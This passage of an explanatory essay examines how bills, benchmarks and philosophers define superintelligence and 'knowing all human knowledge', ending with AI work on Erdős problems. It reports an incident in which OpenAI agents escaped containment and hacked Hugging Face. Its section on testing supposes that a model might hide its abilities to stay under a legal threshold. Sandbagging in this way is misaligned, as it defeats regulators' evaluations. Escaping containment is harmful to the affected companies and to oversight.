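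In *Can Trump force Americans to call AI ‘super intelligence’?*, the free-speech organisation FIRE asks who would have to use the term. An agency can generally tell its employees which words to use in official communications, but FIRE argues that forcing companies to adopt the president's value judgment about a technology would raise serious First Amendment problems. A mandatory term could also defeat the purpose of disclosure, because an investor who reads that a retailer uses "super intelligence" might expect something more impressive than a program that forecasts demand for its products.

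### How US bills define artificial superintelligence

Two proposals in Congress set some standard of ability. The older one is the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced exactly a year before Trump's order. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", all of these characteristics:

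- Autonomy: it can enable a device or software to work effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- Human-level performance: it can match or exceed humans across most domains or tasks, including those related to decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour.
- Self-modification: it could potentially change or enhance its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control", which would pose substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

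With A, H and M for the three characteristics, and leaving aside the clause about easy modification, the definition is

artificial superintelligence ⇔ (A ∧ H ∧ M)

The bill's definition mentions learning, as *Levels of AGI* does, but only as one of the areas that H covers. It doesn't mention knowledge. The bill sets a far lower bar for ability than Bostrom does, because matching humans across most domains is enough. But because of M, a machine that greatly outperforms people at everything wouldn't qualify under the bill if it had no way to modify itself, though Bostrom would call it superintelligent. M makes a particular kind of danger part of the definition, which makes sense in a bill about risk but would be awkward for a researcher who wanted to ask whether superintelligence is dangerous.

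The bill's penalties apply to developers of any "advanced" system, meaning one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, whether or not it meets this definition. A data centre that performed 10¹⁹ operations a second would pass this threshold in about 116 days. The bill would require these developers to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and supply their code, training data and model parameters on request. A developer who refused, or who released the system without complying, would face a fine of at least a million dollars a day.

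In the bill, the definition of superintelligence would only guide the department's research. Department staff would help Congress judge whether systems might reach superintelligence, and develop options for the government, possibly including nationalisation. As of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* listed no action on the bill since it was referred to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced.

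Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a more drastic bill on 3 September 2026. A summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two ways for a system to count as artificial superintelligence. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or be easy to modify so that it does. Or it can be capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing or undermining the US government. With B for the broad range and D for disempowerment, this is

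artificial superintelligence ⇔ (B ∨ D)

The "or" makes the category much wider. A program that was very good at cyberattacks and political manipulation but very bad at geometry might satisfy D. A system with no dangerous skills might satisfy B just by being as good as people at many things, which is roughly what most researchers call AGI. The bill would prohibit both systems. People who violated the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty".

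Sanders's office has also described the target more narrowly, as systems that "surpass human intelligence", according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. Unlike the summary, this wording would allow a system exactly as good as people at everything, unless it could disempower humanity or had some other prohibited ability. The final wording may differ from both, because Sanders and Casar announced the bill without releasing its full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

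The announcement also mentioned an incident from July 2026, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. A law could deal with such incidents without defining superintelligence. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill, for example, separately defines an "adverse AI incident", which includes cases where a system acts against its operators' instructions or deceives them, whether or not it is better than people at anything. Lau and colleagues relay a report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. That rule would regulate how developers build a model, whatever the model can do.

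### One chatbot under each definition

A hypothetical chatbot recalls facts extremely well, including the boiling point of xenon, the ruling in an obscure court case and the plot of a forgotten Portuguese novel. But when a headteacher asks it to manage a three-month school renovation, it orders the windows twice and loses track of the budget in the second week. Its weights don't change, and it keeps no notes between conversations.

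| Definition | Does it cover the chatbot? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | No | Long projects are too large a share of cognitive tasks to ignore |
| Tegmark | No | Humanity as a whole can renovate schools |
| Zuckerberg | No | One clear weakness is enough to exclude it |
| Son | Unclear | His multiple has no unit |
| Executive Order 14434 | Yes | It makes recommendations in pursuit of human goals |
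| Hawley and Blumenthal | No | It lacks autonomy |
| Sanders and Casar | Possibly | It depends on what a "broad range of domains or tasks" means |
| Proposed definition | No | It retains nothing that users teach it |

So in 2026 a federal agency would call this chatbot a super intelligence, while the petition's signatories would probably see it as a tool.

The Sanders and Casar definition is the hardest to apply. The chatbot answers questions on chemistry, law and literature at least as well as most people. If those subjects count as separate domains, it already covers part of a broad range. But if matching humans in law means doing a lawyer's job, which can involve running a case for two years, the chatbot does not match them. Before training it, its makers would need to know which reading a court would choose.

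The clause about easy modification could also change the result. Suppose a programmer spends a weekend writing software that splits long projects into steps, saves notes and reminds the chatbot of the budget, and the chatbot then completes the renovation. The unmodified chatbot would arguably have already met the autonomy condition, because someone could easily have modified it. Without the clause, a company could avoid the law by selling the chatbot and the software separately. But "easily" could mean a weekend's work for one programmer or a month's work for a large laboratory, and the Hawley and Blumenthal bill doesn't specify which.

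### What a law would have to test

Unlike a petition, a criminal law has to give people fair warning of what it forbids, and US courts can strike down laws that are too vague to do this. To use the proposed definition in such a law, Congress would have to turn both halves into tests with a pass mark, or give a regulator the power to do so.

For the knowledge condition, the law would need to specify a body of knowledge with a cut-off date, a way of drawing questions from it and whether the system may look things up. It would also have to drop the word "all", because a developer could escape a ban on systems that know all human knowledge by removing a single fact from the system.

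A regulator could set a very high pass mark instead. Suppose a system would get a proportion p of all the questions in the collection wrong. The chance that it answers n randomly chosen questions correctly is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

A system that gets one in a thousand questions wrong has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 3,000 questions. So a perfect score would be fairly strong evidence that a system gets fewer than one in a thousand wrong.

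Testing the learning condition requires material that neither the system nor the human participants have seen. A regulator might commission a small artificial language and keep it secret. Two hundred adults and the AI system would take the same thirty lessons, then a test the next day and another a month later. The law would have to specify whether to measure the number of lessons needed to reach a certain level, the level reached after thirty lessons or the amount retained after a month. It would also have to specify which people the system must outperform and by how much.

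The regulator would also have to decide what counts as the system. A frozen model might fail the later test on its own but pass with software that saves notes. Allowing the software seems fair if the human participants can keep their notebooks, but the test would then measure record-keeping as well as learning, in both the people and the AI.

A developer facing a ban would want a low score on either test. The company could train its model to make mistakes, or the model might hide its abilities without being told to. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill lists hiding true capabilities among its examples of scheming. Examiners would need access to the model's parameters and enough time to try to draw out its best performance. Even then, a low score would be weaker evidence than a high one.

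The hardest problem is timing, because examiners can measure what a system knows or how well it learns only after someone has built it, which is too late for a ban on development. This is probably the best argument for thresholds based on computing power, since a developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts. But computing power is a crude substitute for ability, because better training methods can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new threshold, subject to approval by Congress.

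A law could combine the two approaches, using computing power to determine which developers must submit their systems for testing and the test results to determine what happens next. Developers can predict some scores from smaller models, but such a forecast would be weak evidence for sending someone to prison.

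## What it would mean to know all human knowledge

To test whether an AI knows all human knowledge, an examiner would have to decide what that knowledge includes. Public text, such as books, journals, websites, court rulings and computer code, is the obvious part. People also keep private records, such as medical files and company email. They have unwritten local knowledge, such as which lift in a building sticks on cold mornings, and skills they can't put into words. A system trained on recorded data could acquire some of these kinds of knowledge far more easily than others.

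### Public text and private records

A system could in principle take in all public text, and developers already train language models on a large share of it. In practice, the gaps are text that nobody has scanned and facts that appear only once. A model learns a fact that appears on thousands of web pages much more reliably than one that appears in a single pamphlet.

Private records would be just as easy to train on, but hospitals, banks, armies and rival companies have good reasons not to hand them over, and no developer could lawfully collect them all. It would also be strange to deny that a machine was superintelligent because it hadn't read everyone's private letters.

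### Local knowledge

The economist Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the knowledge an economy runs on never exists in one place, but as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate individuals. His examples include a shipper who earns a living by filling half-empty cargo steamers and an estate agent who knows about temporary opportunities. He thought a committee of experts might well have the best scientific knowledge, but that no central authority could have this knowledge of particular times and places. The authority would have to work from statistics, which lump together goods that differ in location and quality.

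The point about statistics is weaker today. A machine can read millions of individual records without adding them up first, and much of what Hayek's shipper knew is now in booking databases. But this knowledge also expires. A ship that is half empty on Tuesday may be full by Thursday, so a frozen model trained last spring can't have that information in its parameters. Someone would have to put it in the context window. Some of this knowledge has never been recorded, such as a foreman's hunch that one of the packers would make a good mechanic.

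Hayek also explained why people can often do without such knowledge. If a tin mine closes, for example, the price of tin rises and manufacturers all over the world use less of it, though hardly any of them know why it became scarce. A machine could respond to prices in the same way. So a system might outperform people at running a business even if no system could ever collect all local knowledge.

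### Knowing how

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) imagined a clever chess player telling a stupid one every rule and tactical maxim he could think of. The stupid player memorises and recites them but still plays badly, because he doesn't notice which maxim fits the position or can't see how to apply it. Another maxim about when to use the others wouldn't help, since he would have to apply that one too, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something can't be reduced to knowing facts.

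One could object that the stupid player doesn't really know the maxims and has only memorized some sentences. Ryle replied that a person can be good or bad at thinking of the right maxim at the right moment, so doing this already takes know-how. The proposed definition has a problem either way. If the player does know the maxims, a system could know everything ever written about chess and still lose to a schoolchild. If he doesn't, knowing includes being able to apply what one knows, and the knowledge condition becomes partly a test of performance.

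If "all human knowledge" includes all human know-how, a system that meets the knowledge condition can compose a fugue, settle a strike and land a helicopter in fog as well as the best humans at each. The condition would then amount to a performance definition that requires the machine to match the best humans but not to beat them.

### Skills that people can't describe

The chemist and philosopher Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, pointed out that a cyclist may ride perfectly well with no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of how he keeps his balance. Similarly, we recognise a friend's face at a glance, but any description we could give would fit millions of other people. Polanyi mentions that witnesses assembled likenesses for the British police from a file of 550 facial features, but the result was only one clue among others. Medical students can read about the symptoms of a disease in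 a textbook, but they learn to recognise it at the bedside, under a teacher's guidance.

A machine trained on recorded data may still have such knowledge. Simić, Olarte Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Web and Creative AI*, note that language models rely on people's capacity to formulate knowledge and write it down, but people can also record things that they can't describe. For example, face-recognition software learns from photographs, and nobody has to tell it which features distinguish one cousin from another.

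*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could extract this kind of knowledge from records of experts at work. The records were conversations in which young children made arithmetic mistakes and expert tutors replied. Earlier research had used interviews with four expert tutors to produce a three-step account of how such tutors respond. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked it to work out the experts' thinking. They then recruited people with no experience of tutoring maths, gave them different guidance and asked them to reply to new mistakes.

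GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. Novices without guidance scored on average 0.84 points below the experts. Those who had the experts' account scored 0.43 below, and those who had the model's account scored about the same as the experts. When GPT-4o wrote its account without seeing the recorded conversations, it helped no more than the experts' account did, so the recordings seem to have supplied something the experts' account lacked.

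That something was mostly kindness. The model's account told tutors to acknowledge the child's effort and end with encouragement, while the experts' account listed encouragement as one option among many. The researchers found no significant difference in usefulness between the two accounts. A language model also did the scoring, although experienced tutors rated a sample of the replies as a check. The experiment shows that a model can describe something experts do but fail to mention, at least when the skill is writing a few sentences to a child.

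Skills that depend on a body are harder to learn from records. A video of a cyclist doesn't record the pressure on each pedal or the feeling of starting to fall. A robot could learn to ride by practising, but it would be learning from its own falls, not from human records. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) recounts how Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that rules can't capture such know-how, and how Harry Collins later argued that deep learning doesn't acquire the social understanding on which intelligence depends. For example, knowing when a joke at a funeral is welcome seems to come from living among the mourners. Novels and letters record a lot of this understanding, so a model could have part of it, but customs change after the training data ends.

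Philosophers disagree about why people can't put these skills into words. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) reports that Collins thought physics could in principle explain cycling completely, but that riders can't compute fast enough to use the rules. The paper argues instead that tacit knowledge can't be written down at any length. This dispute matters less for a neural network than for anyone who wants a rulebook, because a network can learn to recognise faces without one.

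### From storing a fact to using it

Grapefruit juice can raise the level of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, in the blood. A system might know this in at least four ways:

- It has stored the fact if it can answer a direct question about grapefruit and simvastatin.
- It can retrieve the fact when it matters if a user who mentions taking simvastatin asks for a week of breakfast ideas, and it leaves out the grapefruit without a reminder.
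- It believes the fact reliably if it gives the same answer however the user phrases the question, and doesn't back down when the user insists that the whole thing is a myth.
- It sees what follows if it also warns the user about a cocktail made with grapefruit juice.

Knowledge is easy to possess if storing it is enough. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) defines knowledge so broadly that even a pocket calculator contains some, though it never learns anything. Ryle had a stricter standard. He thought that someone who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but can't use it to work out a related distance has only "museum-possession" of that knowledge, as opposed to "workshop-possession", which includes being able to use it. The knowledge condition presumably requires workshop-possession.

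Correct answers alone don't show which kind a model has. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example of a program that tells cats from dogs. It might be using the shape of the ears or the pupils, and its answers on ordinary photographs don't show which. Researchers can find out more by changing something inside the model. In one experiment Budding describes, researchers altered a model's parameters so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. Afterwards the model also wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. The stored fact was apparently producing the model's answers, even to questions that didn't ask for it directly.

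Budding takes such results as preliminary evidence that language models have tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if an internal structure corresponds to the rule and guides the system's behaviour, even though the rule isn't written anywhere. Budding grants that calling this "knowledge" is controversial, since many philosophers reserve the word for justified true belief, which requires concepts such as "France" and "capital".

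Wang and Ji (2025), in *AGI as Second Being*, also wouldn't apply the word to current models. They argue that a system doesn't understand what it is saying if it answers A today and B tomorrow under identical conditions and can't explain the change. They offer no experiments to show how often models do this, but it is reasonable to expect a system that supposedly knows everything to answer consistently or explain why its answer changed. An examiner could check by asking each question several times, in different words and on different days.

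### Logical omniscience

Seeing what follows from a fact can't mean seeing everything that follows. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Standard formal theories of knowledge assume that

if a system knows p, and knows that p implies q, then it knows q

and that it knows every truth of logic. Each step looks harmless. But a system that satisfies both assumptions can apply them again and again, so it knows every consequence of what it knows, however remote. The rules of chess fit on a page, and they settle whether White can force a win. On this theory, everyone who knows the rules knows the answer. In fact nobody does.

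In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every set of premises and every conclusion, whether the conclusion follows. So if knowing all human knowledge meant knowing all of its consequences, no computer could do it, however fast.

A definition of knowing all human knowledge would be too lenient if it ignored the consequences of that knowledge altogether. Ryle described a pupil who understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion but can't see that one follows from the other. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. He recites this along with the premises and still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. A system like this pupil could have every sentence in the library and be unable to answer a question that required combining information from two books.

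A workable standard between these extremes could require the system to draw any conclusion that a competent specialist would reach within, say, a day. The limit is arbitrary, but an examiner can apply it, and it doesn't hold a machine to a standard of logic that no human meets.

Even by this modest standard, a system that holds many people's knowledge could know things that follow from human knowledge but that no human knows. Suppose an engineer knows that a bridge's bolts are made of a certain alloy, and a metallurgist in another country knows that the alloy cracks below minus 30 degrees. Neither knows that the bridge is unsafe in a hard winter, but a system that had read both their reports could work it out in a moment. Whether combining facts in this way amounts to much scientific discovery is a separate question.

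### When sources disagree

Hayek called the dispersed knowledge of society frequently contradictory, and any large library contains contradictions too. Medical textbooks of the 1970s attributed stomach ulcers largely to stress and acid. Later ones attribute most ulcers to a bacterium or common painkillers. A system can't know both accounts to be true, since nobody can know something false. "All human knowledge" must therefore exclude some of what people have written or believed.

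Believing all of it would be disastrous for a system that also drew conclusions, because in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction. From "the Nile is longer than the Amazon", the system can infer "the Nile is longer than the Amazon or the Moon is made of cheese". If it also believes that the Nile is not longer, it can conclude that the Moon is made of cheese.

A fair requirement is that the system knows who claims what and why, and that its confidence matches the evidence. Requiring it to believe only the true side of every dispute would ask for more than human knowledge, because it would have to settle questions that experts haven't settled. On ulcers, it should say that doctors used to blame stress and that the evidence now clearly favours other causes. On an open dispute between historians, it should describe the disagreement rather than simply pick a winner. Wang and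 Ji similarly require an intelligent system to reconcile conflicting claims and give its reasons.

Training on text doesn't guarantee this. A language model trained on both generations of textbooks can continue a passage in the style of either, so its answer about ulcers may depend on which style the question resembles. Developers can reward the better-supported answer in further training, but only for disputes that they or their raters know about.

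### How researchers measure factual knowledge

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI collected the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam from specialists in more than a hundred subjects, including ancient languages, anatomy and mathematics. Each question has a short answer that a grader can check. The organisers tested submissions on the leading models of the time and generally rejected those the models could answer, so the low early scores were partly a result of the design.

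In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on the full set. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.4% on the text-only set, which leaves out the questions with images. The scores aren't strictly comparable, but the change in question set can't account for a rise of this size. Some of the gain probably reflects better reasoning rather than more knowledge, since many questions require a calculation or a proof as well as a fact.

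The exam's headline score, like that of most tests, counts a wrong answer and "I don't know" as equally bad, so a model loses nothing by guessing. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) present a benchmark that penalises hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. The models can't look anything up, and their instructions say that it is better to admit not knowing than to answer wrongly. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces a typical question, which asks in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given".

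With c, p, i and a for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstained answers, the score is

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The score runs from −100 to 100. Suppose a model estimates that its best answer has a probability x of being right. On an ordinary test, answering earns x points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so the model should always answer. On this test, a wrong answer loses a point, so answering earns x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1 on average, which is positive only if x is more than a half. A much harsher penalty might be appropriate for medical advice. If a wrong answer lost nine points, the model should answer only if x were above 90%.

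When Jackson and colleagues published their results in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate, each answering 39% of the questions correctly. But on the questions GPT-5 didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time rather than abstaining. It therefore answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly, giving it an index of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8. It answered slightly fewer questions correctly than GPT-5 but abstained more often when it didn't know.

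Scores have risen quickly since then. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached 13 within weeks, mainly through better accuracy. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, keeps a running table, in which the highest accuracy in April 2026 was 57%, for GPT-5.5. By August, its *All evaluations* had Claude Fable 5 in first place, with 65% accuracy and an index of 43. The company has revised the benchmark, so small differences between dates may mean little.

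The August figures imply that Claude Fable 5 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. When it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer about six times out of ten, despite instructions to abstain when unsure. The lowest hallucination rate in the table was 1%, from a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, which presumably declined to answer almost everything it didn't know. A system that knew all human knowledge would need high accuracy and a low hallucination rate, and in August no model came close to having both.

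These tests are also narrow. The questions in AA-Omniscience call for names, dates and numbers, so it mostly measures whether a model has stored a fact and can produce it on request. It doesn't show whether the model would recall the fact unprompted during another task, such as planning someone's breakfast. A model's total score can also stay stable while its individual answers change from one attempt to the next.

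### One person or everyone

Noahpinion argues that a single human can be an expert in one or two complex subjects, while an AI can be an expert in all of them at once. AA-Omniscience gives a rough way to check this, because its questions are hard enough that only an expert in the field should know the answer. If its 42 topics were equally large, a person who knew everything in two of them and abstained from the other 40 would get 2/42 of the questions right and score about 4.8.

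The best model in November 2025 got exactly the same score. Its accuracy was 36% to her 5%, but its false answers cancelled out that lead. She would have to master 18 of the 42 topics to match the leading score of August 2026. So models passed any individual in breadth some time ago if false answers aren't penalized, and they have now done so even with the penalty.

Having more breadth than a person still isn't the same as knowing everything that the person knows. No model knows where she left her keys or what her grandmother called the cat. Write H₁, H₂ and so on for what each living person knows, H for all of it combined, and M for what the machine knows. Breadth requires only that M covers more subjects than any single Hₙ. The literal knowledge condition requires that

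H ⊆ M

which means that everything any human knows, the machine knows too. By this standard, machines don't yet know everything that even one person knows.

The formula also shows that a machine can meet the knowledge condition without knowing anything that people don't already know between them, since M = H is enough. Such a machine would know far more than any individual, but only as much as humanity as a whole. If superintelligence means exceeding humanity as a whole, meeting the knowledge condition isn't enough. The machine would also have to learn better than people, or exceed humanity through what it does with so much knowledge in one place.

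Humanity also keeps learning, so H grows every day. A frozen model that met the condition one day would fail it the next, as soon as somebody published a new result or learned some everyday fact, such as the birth of a child. A usable version of the condition therefore has to specify the date at which H is measured.

### A version that a system could meet

No system could literally know all human knowledge, because that includes private and local facts that no system could collect. If the condition also covers every logical consequence of what people know, no computer could meet it. If it covers all human know-how, it becomes a test of whether the machine can do everything people can do. Without these parts, the condition would still be very demanding.

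Fix a date, and let Q be the set of all questions that at least one living person could answer, using publicly recorded knowledge up to that date and no more than a day's thought. For each question q in Q, let r(q) be how reliably the machine answers it, over many attempts and wordings, and let b(q) be how reliably the best-placed person does. The machine then knows all public human knowledge if

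r(q) ≥ b(q) for almost every q in Q

The machine should fail on only a few questions, and for those it should usually say that it doesn't know. Where experts disagree, a good answer describes the dispute. Some questions should be practical problems that don't mention the fact needed to solve them, so the machine has to retrieve it unprompted. The machine doesn't need to have private or local information in advance, but it should be able to use that information when given it.

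The examiner would have to choose a figure for "almost every", such as 99.9%, and a way of selecting questions that doesn't favour popular subjects. This version is a performance definition restricted to answering questions. It compares the AI with the best human in each field and specifies no margin between them.

The examiner would also have to decide whether the machine may look things up. Allowing this seems fair, because human experts consult books, but it would make the condition much easier to meet. Knowledge in the parameters would still matter because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, a model has to understand the context and acronyms in a question before it can search for the answer efficiently.

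The systems of 2026 don't meet this version without lookup. Claude Fable 5 missed about a third of the questions in AA-Omniscience, though an expert in the relevant field could presumably answer nearly all of them. A model with a good search engine would probably miss far fewer, since the questions come from published sources. But finding a published date is the easiest part of the test, and a high score on such questions wouldn't show that the model could solve the practical problems in Q or recognise which sources to trust.

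## Whether broad knowledge gives superhuman ability

Suppose that a future system did know all public human knowledge in this sense. Many people would expect it to be superhuman, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Expertise in a field consists largely of knowledge about it.
2. A system with the knowledge of every field is therefore an expert in every field.
3. It can also connect facts from different fields, which a specialist in one field can't do.
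4. So it exceeds any human.

This is partly right, since a doctor who knows a thousand diseases will usually diagnose better than an equally clever doctor who knows fifty. But the word "largely" means that experts may also have something besides knowledge, and a system that lacked it could know every field without being an expert in any.

### What chess masters know

The best-known evidence that expertise is mostly knowledge comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon let a master, a good club player and a beginner look at positions from real games for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. On the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the beginner.

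Chase and Simon concluded that the master recognised familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembered each group as one item. His memory wasn't better in general. They guessed that a master knows about 50,000 such patterns. On their view, masters find good moves quickly because a familiar pattern reminds them of the moves that suit it.

The experiment measured memory, though, not playing strength. Ericsson and Harris (1990) later trained a student who didn't play chess to recall positions. After about fifty hours of practice, she recalled them roughly as well as a master, but this didn't make her a strong player. Perhaps she learned the wrong patterns, since masters associate theirs with good moves. If so, a master's knowledge includes knowing what to do, which Ryle thought no list of facts could supply.

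IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a much cruder understanding of positions than he did, but it examined about 200 million of them a second. A machine can make up for missing knowledge with search, and perhaps for limited search with knowledge. Human expertise may consist largely of knowledge because people search so slowly.

### Cyc

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by typing it in. His staff wrote facts and rules in a formal language, including things too obvious for any encyclopedia, such as that dead people stay dead. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1991), by Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, argues that a system performs well mainly because of the specific knowledge it can use, and that in unexpected situations it needs broad knowledge to fall back on, including analogies from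 distant fields. They expected Cyc to learn largely by reading once it knew enough.

By the time Lenat died in 2023, the project had taken roughly two thousand person-years and Cyc contained tens of millions of statements. Businesses and hospitals used it for particular tasks. It never taught itself by reading on the scale its founders had hoped, and it didn't become an expert in every field.

Lenat's defenders can say that Cyc never had enough knowledge, or the right kind. Much of what people know is hard to write down in any language, let alone a formal one. But more facts would also have made Cyc's knowledge harder to search. Every new fact can combine with all the others, so a program looking for a chain of reasoning has more dead ends to explore and needs better ways of searching. Lenat's team found general-purpose inference far too slow and wrote more than a thousand specialised reasoning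 modules to speed it up.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The information scientist Don Swanson gave the classic example of how connecting fields leads to discoveries. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), he brought together two sets of medical articles that didn't cite each other. One set reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump, and affects how blood vessels react. The other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have viscous blood, sticky platelets and vessels that constrict too easily. Nobody had published the obvious suggestion that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

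If A affects B, and B affects C, then A may affect C. The effect isn't certain, since fish oil, for example, could thin the blood too little to help people with Raynaud's. A small controlled trial published in 1989 found that fish oil helped people tolerate cold for longer if they had Raynaud's on its own, but not if they had it as part of another disease.

Swanson's discovery needed no new experiment and no great feat of logic. It needed someone to put two facts side by side, and a system that had read everything would already have both. The trouble is the number of facts that one could put side by side. With n facts there are

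n(n − 1)/2

pairs. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs, and a system that spent one second on each would need nearly 16,000 years. Almost all of the pairs would be worthless, like fish oil and the height of the Eiffel Tower. Someone who knows everything still has to pick the promising pairs and recognise a good one.

### Patel's challenge

In August 2023 Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on his podcast why language models hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery, even though they had memorised a large part of what people have written. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice, for example, that two medical facts together pointed to a cure.

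This is a good test of the argument that broad knowledge gives superhuman ability. If a system that knows every field can easily find connections between them, the models of 2023 should have produced hundreds of results like Swanson's.

The lack of discoveries by chatbots has at least two innocent explanations. A chatbot computes only when someone gives it a task, and few people were asking for discoveries. People also miss most of the connections between things they know. But under either explanation, a system must still do something with its knowledge to make discoveries, so neither supports the argument that broad knowledge is enough for superhuman ability. In his Nautilus interview, Zenil says that language models have compressed almost all human knowledge but can do only very basic abstract reasoning on their own. He credits the recent mathematical proofs to systems that combine language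 models with symbolic tools.

Broad knowledge can be useful without new reasoning, as an episode from October 2025 shows. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a website listing the hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published, which was useful because Bloom had missed them.

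### Erdős Problem 1196

Six months later a model solved one that really was open. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt without knowing its history. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that the model took about 80 minutes to find a proof and another 30 to write it up.

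The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as {4, 6, 9}. Erdős gave each such set A a score,

f(A) = Σ 1/(a log a)

where the sum runs over every number a in A. With András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi, he conjectured that if all the numbers in A are large, the score can't be much more than 1. The best earlier result, by the Stanford mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman, was about 1.399.

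*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* explains the method, which Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) developed from the model's output. The method uses chains made by starting with a number and dividing repeatedly until reaching 1, such as 12, 6, 3, 1. Each number in a chain divides the ones before it, so a primitive set A can contain at most one of them. If a random process produces such chains, the probabilities that it passes through each member of A add up to at most 1. If the process passes through each large number a with a probability of almost exactly 1/(a log a), the conjecture follows.

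The remaining task is to find a process with those probabilities. Earlier work had in effect always divided by the largest prime factor, so 12 went to 4. This gives the wrong probabilities, and in its simplest form it proves only that the score is at most about 1.78. The new process chooses at random, going from n to n/q with probability

Λ(q)/log n

where Λ(q), the von Mangoldt function, is log p if q is a power of the prime p and zero otherwise. From 12 it goes to 4 about 44% of the time, and to 6 or 3 about 28% of the time each. Run in reverse, starting from 1, it has almost exactly the right probabilities.

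People who had tried the problem before needed a different approach, not broader knowledge. Number theorists have used the von Mangoldt function since the nineteenth century, and random processes of this kind, known as Markov chains, are standard in probability theory. The model did connect two areas, but specialists in primitive sets already knew the von Mangoldt function, whereas Swanson's two sets of articles had different readers. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA and one of the paper's authors, told Scientific American that those who tried the problem had all begun with the same standard moves and made "a slight wrong turn at move one".

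The model could follow an unusual first move for over an hour, and it could draw on whatever it had learned in training about which moves are promising. GPT-5 had presumably been trained on nearly the same mathematics. So better reasoning probably explains most of the progress from finding old proofs in October to finding a new one in April, although OpenAI hasn't published enough about the two models to be sure. We also don't know how many other problems Price had tried without success.

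Wang and Ji would probably not be impressed by a new combination of old ingredients. They write that breadth can't replace the ability to create new categories, and that language models only recombine what they have read. They also require a reason why the new structure is better than the old one. On Problem 1196, people supplied much of that reason. Lichtman called the model's raw proof "quite poor", and he and Tao shortened it. In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Tao distinguishes generating a proof, checking it and digesting it, and says that in this case the digesting still needed human experts. But recombining can be enough for a discovery. The same method settled several other conjectures, one of them in another autonomous run of the model.

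### Sixty-eight open problems

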